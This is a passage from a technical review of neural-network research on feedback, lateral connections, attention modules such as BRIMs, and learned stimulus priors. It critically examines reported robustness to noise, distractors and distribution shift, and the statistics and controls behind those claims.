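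It is harder to say which connections were responsible. With only lateral connections, accuracy at the highest noise level was 15.1% on the first pass and 16.0% after four more. With only feedback, it was 11.3% on the first pass, below VGG16, and 16.1% at the end. Feedback alone therefore made the network depend on feedback instead of improving the bottom-up weights, though the feedback then more than made up for the weaker first pass. The first pass improved only with lateral connections, and it was best when feedback was present too.

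The fine-tuning itself may also have contributed to the first pass's improvement. The baseline appears to be the standard VGG16. A better comparison would be a copy fine-tuned for equally long without loops, which would show whether the improvement came from the loops or the additional training.

### Feedback that only amplifies

In the networks so far, the top-down signal combines with the bottom-up one through addition or a learned convolution. Kemmerling (2023), in *Feedback-Gated Rectified Linear Units*, used it for gating instead. If s is a unit's summed bottom-up input and d its feedback, the unit's output is

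max(0, s) / (1 − min(b·d/c, b))

The constants b and c set the maximum gain and the amount of feedback needed to reach it. With the best values for handwritten digits, b = 0.95 and c = 5, a unit's output is unchanged without feedback, multiplied by about 1.9 at a feedback of 2.5, and multiplied by 20 at a feedback of 5 or more. Feedback alone can't activate a unit, because without bottom-up input the gain multiplies zero.

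Kemmerling tested this in autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. He trained them without noise, then added Gaussian noise to the units' inputs on both passes. Feedback made the digit autoencoder more robust, but it made an autoencoder for CIFAR-10 photographs much more sensitive to even small amounts of noise. The photograph network was convolutional, and all the units of a filter shared one feedback signal, so the difference may not be due to the images.

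The digit result may not depend on what the feedback contained. Most units had the maximum gain most of the time. In a version where every layer received feedback from all the layers above it, only one of the ten units in the narrowest layer changed its gain from image to image, and that unit seemed to control the overall brightness of the reconstruction.

A constant gain can protect against noise of a fixed size. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two layers, and each layer adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. If we ignore the rectifier, the final signal-to-noise ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the first layer multiplies its output by 10, the signal becomes 10 and the total noise becomes √(100 + 1), so the ratio is almost 1. The gain amplifies the first layer's noise along with the signal, but it makes the second layer's noise negligible.

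Without noise, Kemmerling compared learned feedback with a constant gain of 10. Learned feedback gave better reconstructions by the end of training, so its content helped somewhat. Repeating the comparison with noise would show whether the robustness came from the content or from the amplification.

### Deep Feedback Models

Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, feed the output of a whole network back to its input. On each pass, the network receives the image together with a feedback vector from the previous passes. It produces an update to this vector and to a separate vector that a classifier turns into the answer. To keep the loop stable, the basic version gives each pass less weight than the one before:

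new state = old state + e^(−t)·(output of pass t), for t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

The five passes have weights of 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02. The feedback vector starts as random values close to zero, so the first pass contains no information from higher up, yet that pass accounts for 64% of the total weight. Unless later passes produce much larger outputs, the feedback can only adjust the initial result.

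The paper's main claim is that feedback makes networks more robust to noise. To test this, Calhas and Oliveira used a ResNet-18 on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and averaged the results over five seeds:

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at the highest noise level | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 41.83% | 27.80% | 14.03 | 66% |
| Feedforward | 36.31% | 26.04% | 10.27 | 72% |

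The network with feedback was more accurate at every noise level, but its lead shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 1.8 as noise increased, and it kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy. These figures support a claim of better recognition but not of greater robustness. Calhas and Oliveira acknowledge the steeper decline and attribute the narrowing gap to both networks approaching random guessing. But random guessing among 1,000 categories would give 0.1% accuracy, and both networks were above 26%.

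The lower share doesn't prove that feedback made the network fragile either. The additional images the network recognised with feedback may have been harder ones, which are more easily disrupted by noise. The training procedure also adds noise to the training images, so the experiment doesn't test an unfamiliar corruption.

In a second task, labelling every pixel of a photograph, the score fell from 0.047 to 0.034 with feedback and from 0.032 to 0.022 without it. Here the feedback network kept slightly more of its score (72% against 69%). But a perfect score is 1, and we can learn little about robustness from networks that perform this poorly on clean images.

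The most informative experiment used networks trained only on clean images of the retina and tested on eight corruptions. It included a control that runs for the same number of steps but has its feedback vector set to zero. The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Images | ResNet-50, one pass | Repeated passes, no feedback | Repeated passes with feedback |
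|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.707 | 0.725 | 0.722 |
| Reduced brightness | 0.623 | 0.643 | 0.663 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.633 | 0.626 | 0.648 |
| Motion blur | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Speckle noise | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.707 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.701 | 0.692 | 0.691 |
| Average of all eight corruptions | 0.683 | 0.688 | 0.697 |

On average, repeating the passes adds 0.005 and feedback adds another 0.009. Feedback helps most clearly when brightness or contrast is reduced. Under Gaussian noise, feedback makes no difference, and the ordinary ResNet-50 does best of the three. A recurrent network called C-RBP averages 0.694, nearly as much as the full feedback model. The paper classes C-RBP as local recurrence because it lacks feedback to the input.

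All these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016 on clean images for the three networks in the table. Calhas and Oliveira report that feedback performed significantly better than the zero-feedback control across datasets (p = 0.015), but on their five clean medical datasets it did better on two, worse on two and the same on one. The advantage therefore comes from the eight results on corrupted retina images, which are not independent because they come from the same trained networks and altered versions of the same pictures.

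### Noise injection without feedback

The role of dropout in the experiment by Greco and colleagues raises the question of how much robustness noise could provide without feedback. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) studied this in a feedforward network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

They first compared clean and corrupted copies of the same training images to record how a corruption changed the second layer's activity. They then added random noise to that layer, with the same pattern of variances and correlations as those changes. For example, if motion blur tends to raise the activity of two units together, the noise does too. Finally, they froze the layers up to that point and retrained the later ones on clean images. The later layers thus learned to ignore the kinds of changes that the corruption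 produces.

For comparison, they also used unstructured noise of the same total strength, which affects every unit equally and independently. The table gives accuracies averaged over ten runs:

| Corruption or attack | Structured noise | Unstructured noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 30% |
| Black square over part of the image | 78% | 44% | 46% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 62% | 59% |
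| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| AutoPGD, an adaptive version of PGD | 33% | 4% | 0% |

Except on elastic distortion, structured noise produced far larger gains than most feedback networks in this section. But the noise was based on the same type and strength of corruption as the test images, whereas the networks in the dropout experiment had no prior knowledge of the corruption. When the noise was based on a different type of corruption from the one tested, it usually gave little or no benefit. Noise derived from rotated images, for instance, did not protect against blur, although there was some transfer between Gaussian and impulse noise and between snow and brightness.

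Noise derived from one adversarial attack protected against others, but ordinary adversarial training was more effective. Under a PGD attack of moderate strength, adversarial training gave 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for the injected noise. Stronger injected noise reduced accuracy on clean images.

Dropout silences units independently, so it resembles unstructured noise more than structured noise. A feedforward network trained with structured noise would therefore be a stronger baseline to compare feedback against than one trained with dropout, at least when the designer knows which corruption to expect.

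### A fixed rule between neighbours

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) adds a fixed rule to each layer, modelled on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. It uses neither feedback nor injected noise. The rule depends on a unit's eight neighbouring positions in the layer's input. A unit that is off gets a high output if about five of the eight are on, and a unit that is on keeps a high output if about three are. Units between off and on get a blend of the two.

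The researchers call this lateral inhibition, although the rule can also excite units. Unlike the lateral connections discussed above, the rule isn't recurrent and has no weights to learn, so training can only adapt the rest of the network to it.

They tested it on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, none of which appeared in training, at nine levels of severity. They report substantially better accuracy than in otherwise identical networks without the rule, though the rule lowers clean accuracy somewhat. To separate the two effects, they also trained pairs of small networks until both networks in a pair reached the same accuracy on clean validation images. The ImageNet test of Calhas and Oliveira lacks this control.

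Part of the benefit may come from averaging neighbouring pixels. When noise affects each pixel independently, the noise in the mean of eight neighbours has about 35% of the standard deviation of the noise in a single pixel. A local rule can reduce noise this way without any knowledge of objects, so better accuracy under pixel noise is weak evidence that a network uses high-level information. Debris made of digit fragments is harder for such a rule to remove, because neighbouring pixels within a fragment have similar values, as they do within the target.

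## Attention that chooses between input and expectation

Most of the networks above combine bottom-up and top-down signals through connections whose weights are the same for every input. But precision weighting requires a system to rely more on its expectations when the input is poor. Mittal and colleagues designed a network called Bidirectional Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (BRIMs) to make this adjustment. At every step, it computes how much to take from the layer below and the layer above, and it can ignore both.

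### How BRIMs works

BRIMs processes sequences, so it receives an image one pixel at a time, row by row, and classifies the image after the last pixel. The top-down signal at each pixel therefore reflects what the higher layer has computed from earlier pixels, not from an earlier pass over the whole image.

The network has two layers, and each consists of modules, which are small recurrent networks with their own weights. For handwritten digits, the lower layer has six modules of 50 units and the upper layer has three of 100. At each step, a layer goes through four stages:

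1. Each module computes a query, which is a list of numbers, from its own previous state. Three sources each supply a key and a value: the current state of the layer below, the previous state of the layer above, and a null input made of zeros. The value is the content a source can pass on, and the key determines how well the source matches a query.
2. A softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. The module receives the average of the three values, weighted accordingly.
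3. The modules with the least weight on the null input become active (four of the six in the lower layer, for example). Each active module updates its state using this weighted average, while the others keep their old state.
4. The active modules use a second attention step to read from all the modules in their own layer, and add the result to their state. This communication is lateral.

For the lowest layer, the current pixel takes the place of the layer below. The top layer has nothing above it, so its modules divide their attention between the layer below and the null input.

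The score s of a source is the dot product of its key k and the query q (the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers), divided by the square root of their length d:

s = q·k / √d

weight of a source = exp(s) / (sum of exp(s) over the three sources)

Suppose a module in the lower layer has scores of 2 for the input, 1 for the layer above and 0 for the null input. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the input gets two-thirds of the weight. If the score of the input then falls to 0, the weights change as follows:

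| Source | Score | Weight | Score with a weaker input | Weight with a weaker input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Layer above | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Null | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 |

The layer above now has more than twice the weight, although its score is the same. The weight on the null input has also risen, which makes the module more likely to become inactive and keep its old state. This is another way to ignore a poor input, but only some modules can be inactive at once because the number of active modules is fixed.

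A low score means a key matches a query poorly, not necessarily that the input is noisy, because the formula contains no estimate of the noise. A distractor that resembles the target could match the query well and receive a large weight. BRIMs learns its queries and keys only by reducing its errors on the task, so it can learn to give noisy inputs low scores only if doing so reduces those errors during training.

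### What the top-down connections add

Mittal and colleagues trained BRIMs on small images and tested them on larger ones. The digits grew from 14 × 14 pixels to as much as 24 × 24, and the CIFAR-10 photographs from 16 × 16 to 32 × 32. This lengthens the sequences considerably, from 196 pixels to as many as 576 for the digits. It also changes their timing, since the pixel directly below another arrives 14 steps later in training but up to 24 steps later in the test. The test therefore measures robustness to a distribution shift. The larger images contain no added noise or second object, although Mittal and colleagues point out that they have many uninformative regions that a network must learn to ignore.

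To find out which parts of the design mattered, they removed them in different combinations. Some of the comparison networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory), standard recurrent networks with gates that control what they remember. The table shows the accuracy of the two-layer networks at the largest size, averaged over three trials:

| Network | Digits, no top-down | Digits, top-down | Photographs, no top-down | Photographs, top-down |
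|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22.9% | 25.3% | 33.2% | 42.1% |
| LSTM with attention | 31.0% | 20.8% | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| Attention and modules (BRIMs when top-down) | 50.3% | 51.4% | 46.8% | 52.2% |

The last row is a good control for the top-down signal because the modular network without top-down connections still has two layers and lateral communication, and takes the same number of steps. Top-down connections improved its accuracy by 5.4 points on photographs but only 1.1 on digits. Adding modules to the attention LSTM without top-down connections made a much larger difference on digits, raising accuracy by 19.3 points.

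Mittal and colleagues argue that modules are critical because they let specific top-down signals combine with specific bottom-up ones. The digit results fit this explanation, since top-down connections lowered the accuracy of the attention LSTM, which has no modules, by 10.2 points. The photograph results fit it less well, because the LSTM with neither attention nor modules gained the most from top-down connections (8.9 points).

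The 1.1-point gain on digits may also be due to chance, as the results include no measure of variation between trials. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), by Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, presented RIMs, the single-layer predecessor of BRIMs, whose results changed by far more than 1.1 points with the number of active modules. On the largest digits, RIMs scored 38.1% with four of its six modules active, 22.1% with five and 30.9% with all six. The two papers also give different scores for RIMs on 19 × 19 digits, 73.4% in the original and 67.1% in the BRIMs paper. BRIMs scored 74.2% at this size, so its lead over RIMs is either 0.8 or 7.1 points.

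If top-down signals protect against the change in size, their benefit should grow as the images get larger. The benefit grew on photographs, from 2.9 points at 19 × 19 to 5.4 at 32 × 32, but shrank on digits, from 3.2 points at 16 × 16 to 1.1 at 24 × 24. Accuracy at the training size would help interpret these trends, but the results cover only larger sizes.

Network size probably doesn't explain why BRIMs outperformed the LSTM. Both had about 1.5 million parameters in the tests on photographs, and larger LSTMs did 2–3% worse.

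### Noise and distractors in RIMs

Goyal and colleagues tested RIMs with noise and with distractors. RIMs has only one layer, so its modules divide their attention between the input and the null input. Goyal and colleagues call this top-down attention because each module's state determines what it reads. But that state belongs to the same layer, so the influence is lateral, and any robustness doesn't depend on a higher layer.

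For the noise test, the networks learned to control a simulated running animal by imitating an expert. They saw only rendered images of the animal. In the test, the researchers added noise to its joints and measured the reward, which is higher for better control:

| Network | Reward without noise | Reward with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5,400 | 2,500 |
| RIMs, three of six modules active | 5,300 | 3,800 |
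| RIMs, all six modules active | 5,500 | 2,700 |
| RIMs without attention to the input | 5,400 | 3,200 |

Keeping some modules inactive seems to have mattered most. With all six active, RIMs did hardly better than the LSTM and worse than the version without attention to the input. Inactive modules keep their state, so a disturbance at one step cannot directly affect the whole network. The noise moved the animal's joints, so this experiment tested whether the networks could control an animal in unfamiliar positions rather than interpret degraded images.

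In the distractor test, an agent in a simulated grid had to fetch a particular object from among others while seeing only the squares ahead of it. With familiar distractors, RIMs performed perfectly, while the LSTM performed poorly. With kinds of distractor that had not appeared in training, RIMs no longer performed perfectly but still did far better than the LSTM. So attention over modules can help a network ignore distractors, even without top-down connections.

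### Adding the marked numbers

The adding task tests distractors in a simpler form. The network receives a long list of numbers with markers on some of them and has to output the sum of the marked ones. The rest are distractors. Mittal and colleagues trained BRIMs to add two numbers in lists of 1,000 and tested it on lists of 2,000, with up to ten numbers marked. In a second version, they trained it on lists of 50 with either two or four numbers marked and tested it on lists of 200. The table gives the errors:

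| Marked numbers | Random guess | LSTM, trained on two | BRIMs, trained on two | LSTM, trained on two or four | BRIMs, trained on two or four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.203 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.100 | 0.268 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1.352 | 0.456 | 0.354 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 2.500 | 2.738 | 1.232 | 0.551 | 0.0058 |
| 10 | 9.161 | 17.246 | 11.90 | 3.571 | 2.078 |

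The first row is the clearest test of distractors. The network still adds two numbers, but in the first version the distractors increase from 998 to 1,998. BRIMs made almost no errors, while the LSTM made some. In the other rows, the networks also have to add more numbers than in at least some of their training, so distractors may not be the cause of errors there.

BRIMs trained on two marked numbers did worse than random guessing when tested on ten. The random baseline has an advantage because it uses the number of marked values to choose its guess, but BRIMs probably failed mainly because the correct sums were larger than any in training. The baseline's errors, except the one for four numbers, match the average squared error we would expect if the numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the guesses evenly between 0 and the largest possible sum. If so, no sum in training exceeded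 2, while ten numbers add up to 5 on average. A network that never answered more than 2 would then have an average squared error of at least 9.8, which is worse than guessing.

The second version supports this explanation. Its training sums could reach 4, and a network that never answered more than 4 would have an error of about 1.8 on ten numbers, compared with 2.1 for BRIMs. On the same assumptions, random guessing is also a weak baseline for smaller sums. Always answering 2 for four numbers would give an error of 0.33, lower than the 0.456 of BRIMs trained on two numbers.

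The adding task provides no evidence that the top-down connections helped, because Mittal and colleagues compared BRIMs only with an LSTM and not with a version that lacked these connections. In a similar test by Goyal and colleagues, with lists of 500 numbers in training and 1,000 in the test, RIMs had an error of 0.0 in every configuration, so a higher layer was unnecessary. The input itself shows which numbers to ignore, because the markers arrive with the numbers.

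### Random pixels

Mittal and colleagues also say that BRIMs improves robustness to noisy data. After training the network normally, they replaced some of the pixels in 32 × 32 photographs with random values. As the number of random pixels increased, the attention weight on the input fell and the weight on the higher layer rose. They take this as evidence that the network learns to rely more on expectations and prior knowledge when its input is less reliable. But neither the paper nor its appendix reports the network's accuracy on these noisy images.

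On ordinary test images, the network rarely used the higher layer, which received 2.86% of the attention on average. In 95.1% of images, the higher layer received at least half the attention in five or more of the 1,024 steps.

Greater reliance on the higher layer could raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether that layer is right. Take the weights from the softmax example, and suppose that the correct value of some feature is 1 and the noisy input gives 0.4. The null input contributes nothing:

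| Value from the layer above | Result with the original weights | Result with more weight on the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The shift in attention brings the result closer to 1 when the layer above is nearly right, and moves it further from 1 when that layer is wrong. The layer above could easily be wrong under noise, because it computed its state from earlier pixels of the same noisy image.

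The shift may happen simply because random pixels are unlike the training images and their keys match the queries poorly, rather than because the network learned anything about reliability. Since the weights must add up to 1, any weight the input loses goes to the higher layer or the null input. A weight also doesn't measure how much a source affects the result, as a large weight on a value close to zero has little effect.

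The most direct test would be to compare the accuracy of BRIMs with and without top-down connections at each noise level. To test the shift in attention itself, researchers could show BRIMs a noisy image but fix the attention weights at their values for the clean version. If accuracy dropped, the shift must have been useful.

An experiment with bouncing balls measured both attention and errors. BRIMs received 15 frames of a video and predicted the next 35. Its predictions were better than those of RIMs and an LSTM, including when an invisible curtain hid part of the scene. Attention to the higher layer increased when a ball was behind the curtain. That layer can hold useful information then, since it may have tracked the ball before it disappeared. However, RIMs has only one layer, so the better predictions could come from BRIMs having a second layer rather than from its top-down connections.

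### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication that measures the accuracy of BRIMs on noisy images. The closest follow-up, by several of the same researchers, is *Neural Function Modules with Sparse Arguments* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2020), which applied similar attention to image classifiers that process each image twice. Each layer can attend to a null input or to any layer already computed, including the higher layers from the first pass.

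They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 without occlusion, then covered up to a quarter of each test image with a 16 × 16 box. Accuracy on the covered images was 84.11% with the attention and 82.46% without it. On unobstructed images, it was 96.56% with the attention and 96.27% without it. The attention therefore helped more under occlusion (1.65 points compared to 0.29), which suggests a small gain in robustness beyond the gain in ordinary accuracy.

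Top-down signals may account for only part of such gains. On questions about how objects in a picture relate to one another, accuracy was 68.3% for an ordinary network, 73.1% with attention in a single pass and 75.0% with two passes. A layer in a single pass can attend only to the layers before it, so about 70% of the improvement occurred without top-down signals. Lamb and colleagues report this comparison for clean images but not for occluded ones.

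Another ablation replaced the attention scores of a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with random values at test time. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.5%. The trained network depended on selecting the right layers, but random attention disrupts bottom-up signals as well as top-down ones.

Other work raises doubts about whether attention learns to select modules well. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, built artificial tasks in which an indicator shows which of several rules applies. In one task, for example, each rule is a different weighted sum of two numbers. Ideally, each module would learn one rule, and only the indicator would determine which module to use. Networks that learned to select modules based on the whole input did only slightly better than a single large network. They often failed to focus on the indicator, and in one example a module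 was never active while another handled two rules. When the researchers assigned each rule to its own module in advance, performance improved considerably on tasks with many rules. The paper did not test BRIMs, but BRIMs also has to learn which modules to activate.

*CNT (Conditioning on Noisy Targets)* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) used top-down information only during training. The network received each image with a noisy version of its correct label, and the noise ranged from almost none to enough to make the label unrecognisable. At test time, it received pure noise in place of the label. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 79.21% to 80.23% with one activation function and from 79.93% to 80.33% with another. Networks that received pure noise throughout training scored 79.29% and 79.72%, so the information in the labels may have helped slightly, but the differences are about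 as large as the variation between seeds. The labels gave no benefit on CIFAR-10. Because the noise was in the labels and not in the images, these results don't show robustness to degraded input.

*Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (Santana, Costa and Colombini, 2025) uses the BRIMs architecture in an agent that explores 18 Atari games. Some modules represent the current state of the game, while others predict the next one. The agent earns an internal reward based on the difference between the prediction and what happens, so it seeks out situations that violate its expectations. It often outperformed earlier agents, but game performance isn't a test of whether the top-down connections make perception more robust.

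*Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) reports the accuracy of other recurrent networks on corrupted images. Trained on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, these networks outperformed a ResNet with six times as many parameters on most of 15 corruption types. They can also run for more steps on harder images. Recurrence may therefore provide robustness without a mechanism for choosing between the input and a higher layer.

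## Expectations learned from how often stimuli occur

The higher layer of BRIMs forms its expectations from earlier parts of the same image or sequence. A network can also learn expectations from its training data as a whole, because some stimuli occur there more often than others. These expectations form a prior over answers. For a choice between two stimuli, we can calculate exactly how much this prior improves accuracy if the frequencies stay the same and how much it reduces accuracy if they change.

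### How a prior moves the threshold

Suppose a system decides between stimuli A and B using a single number x, which summarises the evidence. Over many trials, x has a Gaussian distribution centred on d'/2 when the stimulus is A and on −d'/2 when it is B. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so the sensitivity d' is the distance between their centres. The log of the evidence ratio is then

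ln[p(x|A) / p(x|B)] = ½(x + d'/2)² − ½(x − d'/2)² = d'·x

Bayes' rule adds the log prior odds to this. To be right as often as possible, the system should answer A whenever the total is above zero, which means whenever

x > −ln[p(A) / p(B)] / d'

If A and B are equally common, the threshold is at 0, halfway between the two centres. If A is more common, the threshold moves towards B by the log prior odds divided by d'. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the same formula. Dividing by d' makes the shift larger when the evidence is poorer, as in precision weighting.

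For example, if A occurs on 70% of trials and B on 6%, the odds of A among trials with either stimulus are 11.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of those odds is 2.46.

| | d' = 1 | d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the threshold | 2.46 | 0.82 |
| Correct when the stimulus is A | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Correct when the stimulus is B | 2.5% | 75.2% |
| Accuracy if the frequencies hold | 92% | 97% |
| Accuracy if A and B become equally common | 51% | 87% |
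| Accuracy without a prior | 69% | 93% |

With poor evidence, the prior raises accuracy by 23 percentage points while the stimulus frequencies stay the same. However, a system that always answered A would also score 92%, so the evidence contributes almost nothing. Once A and B are equally common, the same threshold lowers accuracy by 18 points. With good evidence, the prior raises accuracy by 4 points under the original frequencies and lowers it by 6 after the change.

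These figures assume that the system adjusts its threshold to the quality of the evidence. If it instead keeps a threshold learned at d' = 3 after the noise triples and lowers d' to 1, its accuracy is 77% when the learned frequencies still hold, compared with 92% if it adjusts the threshold. When A and B are equally common, its accuracy is 69%, about the same as without a prior. A fixed threshold therefore loses most of the prior's benefit under noise but also avoids most of the harm.

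### A moved threshold or a changed signal

Adding 2.46 to x and leaving the threshold at 0 would produce the same answers as moving the threshold, so choices alone can't show whether an expectation changed the decision or the signal. To tell these apart, Bang and Rahnev (2017), in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, compared early and late cues. Thirty people judged whether a rapid series of 30 striped patches tilted left or right on average. The late cue came half a second after the last patch, when it could affect only the decision.

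The threshold shifted by 0.82 between left and right cues when the cue was late and by 0.46 when it was early. The formula gives an optimal shift of 1.13 for two-to-one odds and a d' of about 1.2, so people relied on the cue less than they should have. A change in the decision was enough to explain the effect of the early cues. The brain-recording study *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure* did find a change in sensory processing, using a contrast task. It notes that some of the studies without such an effect used motion or orientation, so whether cues change sensory processing may depend on the task.

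People can also change their expectations quickly, which is harder for a network whose prior is built into its connections. In *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* (2025), 82 people tried to detect faint stimuli on the skin. One group learned the probability of a stimulus at the start of each block of 12 trials, and the other learned it before every trial. In both groups, the threshold was 0.21 lower when a stimulus was likely.

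### Training on one common stimulus

Researchers can record every unit in a network and look directly for changes in the signal. Kular, Kim and colleagues did this in *Feedback promotes efficient-coding while attenuating bias in recurrent neural networks*. Their network has three layers of 200 units, with lateral connections within each layer and both bottom-up and feedback connections between neighbouring layers. Some units are excitatory and others are inhibitory, but only the excitatory units send signals to another layer.

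On each trial, one of six input channels carried a brief signal in noise, and the network had to activate the matching output channel. In the biased condition, one stimulus occurred on 70% of training trials and each of the others on 6%. In the unbiased condition, all six were equally common. The researchers trained 20 networks in each condition, then tested all of them on 2,400 trials with equal numbers of each stimulus. They tested at the training noise level and at one six times higher, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the factor of six applies to the variance or the standard deviation.

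The biased networks averaged 64% correct on these balanced tests, and the unbiased ones averaged 80%. Guessing would give about 17%. The biased networks made most of their errors on the rare stimuli, as we would expect if the threshold had moved.

Part of the gap may arise because training stopped once a network exceeded 90% accuracy on its own mix of stimuli. A biased network could reach 90% by getting every common trial right and only two-thirds of the rare ones, which would give 72% on a balanced test. An unbiased network had to reach 90% across all six stimuli. Some biased networks may therefore have stopped training before they learned the rare stimuli well. Training both groups to the same accuracy on those stimuli would separate the effect of a prior from that of unfinished learning.

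At the higher noise level, accuracy fell by 34 percentage points in the biased networks and 28 in the unbiased ones. Kular and colleagues conclude that noise affected the two groups similarly, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). But the losses varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 16 and 13 points, so a comparison of 20 networks per group could easily miss a real difference of 6 points. If the overall averages weight both noise levels equally, the biased networks fell from about 81% to 47%, losing 42% of their accuracy, while the unbiased ones fell from 94% to 66%, losing 30%.

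### How much each layer encodes

To find out what the layers represented, the researchers trained a separate classifier, or decoder, to identify the stimulus from the activity of a single layer. They trained it on balanced trials, so its training did not bias it toward the common stimulus. The bias index is the decoder's accuracy on the common stimulus minus its average accuracy on the five rare ones. This index rose from 0.13 points at low noise to 15.7 at high noise in the biased networks, and averaged 0.78 in the unbiased networks.

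A prior that moved only the final threshold would leave this index near zero. Training on unequal frequencies therefore seems to have changed the signal as well, so that noisy activity contained more information about the common stimulus than about the rare ones. This bias appeared in all three layers and was slightly larger in the first.

The index could have risen even if the networks relied no more on their expectations when the input was poor. When a decoder identifies nearly every clean stimulus, its accuracy can barely differ between common and rare ones. Suppose it has a d' of 8 for the common stimulus and 6 for a rare one. In a choice between two equally likely alternatives, it would be right more than 99.8% of the time for both, and the index would be 0.1. If noise divides both d' values by four, the common stimulus keeps the same relative advantage in d', but the accuracies fall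 to 84% and 77%, and the index rises to about 7.

### Weakening the feedback

Kular and colleagues then weakened the feedback connections to 70% of their trained strength, either between the second and first layers, between the third and second, or in both places at once. The bias index increased, most strongly in the higher layers. They concluded that feedback had developed during training to protect the rare stimuli by limiting the influence of unequal frequencies.

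However, weakening the feedback also stopped the networks from doing the task. Biased networks dropped to chance when only the feedback from the third layer was weaker, and below chance when both sets of connections were. Unbiased networks dropped below chance in every case. A network that always named the common stimulus would score at chance on a balanced test, which could explain the biased networks' chance-level scores but not the scores below chance. The networks that scored below chance must have given systematically wrong answers or none that counted as correct.

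The decoder still identified an average of 82% of the stimuli from the layers' altered activity, but the output connections could no longer use that activity. As in other ablations, those connections had probably adapted to the steady contribution of the feedback, which here comes only from excitatory units.

A fall in decoding accuracy can also increase the index by itself, as it can under noise. For example, with an average accuracy of 82% and an index of 15, the decoder would identify the common stimulus 94.5% of the time and the rare ones 79.5%. If accuracy for all six had been close to 100% before, the common stimulus would also have become harder to decode, though less so than the rare ones. The paper's claim that weaker feedback "selectively magnified" the common stimulus would then be misleading. A good control would weaken the lateral or bottom-up connections until decoding accuracy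 also falls to 82%. If the index rose by the same amount, the protection of the common stimulus would not be specific to feedback.

In the 2025 conference abstract *Neural networks rely on top-down representations under conditions of uncertainty*, Kular, Kim and colleagues reported that the common stimulus was easier to decode from the final layer when the input was uncertain, especially when there were many possible stimuli. They took this as a sign of strong top-down influence that helps the network process uncertain input. But bottom-up connections trained on the same stimulus frequencies could also produce this bias in the final layer, and the abstract describes no test in which the researchers altered the feedback.

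In the earlier account, top-down signals help with the expected stimulus, while in the later one they protect the unexpected ones. Kular, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose in *Feedback promotes efficient-coding while regulating bias in recurrent neural networks* that feedback does both. This is possible, since the same connections could make all the stimuli more distinct. Testing it would require networks that learn the same unequal frequencies without feedback. If feedback protects rare stimuli, those networks should be worse at recognising them than networks with feedback, even when both are equally accurate on the common stimulus.

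### Delaying the instruction

In the basic task, each stimulus always has the same answer, so a bias in the third layer could reflect a preference for one answer rather than a better representation of one stimulus. To separate these explanations, Kular and colleagues gave each network two rules for matching stimuli to outputs. One rule might match stimulus 1 to output 4, for instance. A cue sent to the third layer indicated which rule applied. Some networks received the cue at the start of the trial, and others only after the stimulus had ended. Networks with the late cue could not determine the answer during the stimulus, so they had to remember the stimulus until the cue arrived.

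The timing of the cue did not affect overall accuracy, but with a late cue, noisy stimuli were harder to decode and the bias in the third layer was larger. The bias therefore doesn't depend on having the answer available from the start, so a simple preference for one output is a less likely explanation. That explanation is still possible, because the decoding results average over the whole period after the stimulus begins, including the time after the network receives the cue.

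Weakening the feedback in these networks again increased the bias most in the third layer. The first layer showed no bias here, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that weaker feedback increases bias in every layer. Networks trained with a late cue also performed better than those trained with an early cue when the feedback from the third layer was weaker. Having to hold a stimulus in memory may have made the late-cue networks less dependent on the exact strength of this feedback.

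### Suppression around the expected stimulus

Each of the six stimuli had its own input channel, so all the rare ones were equally different from the common one. When stimuli vary along a scale, an expectation may affect close neighbours differently from distant ones. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Center-surround inhibition in expectation*, using striped patterns at different angles. A tone correctly predicted the pattern's angle on 75% of trials. On the rest, the pattern was 10°, 20°, 30° or 40° away from the predicted angle. The 24 participants then saw a second pattern and judged which way it was tilted relative to the first.

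The researchers compared each person's ability to detect small differences with a baseline in which the tone predicted nothing. The change from baseline was less favourable at 20° from the expected angle than at 0° or 40°. The same dip appeared when people compared the spacing of the stripes and the angle was irrelevant, so attention to the relevant feature probably didn't cause it. However, these comparisons don't establish that people did worse at 20° than at baseline.

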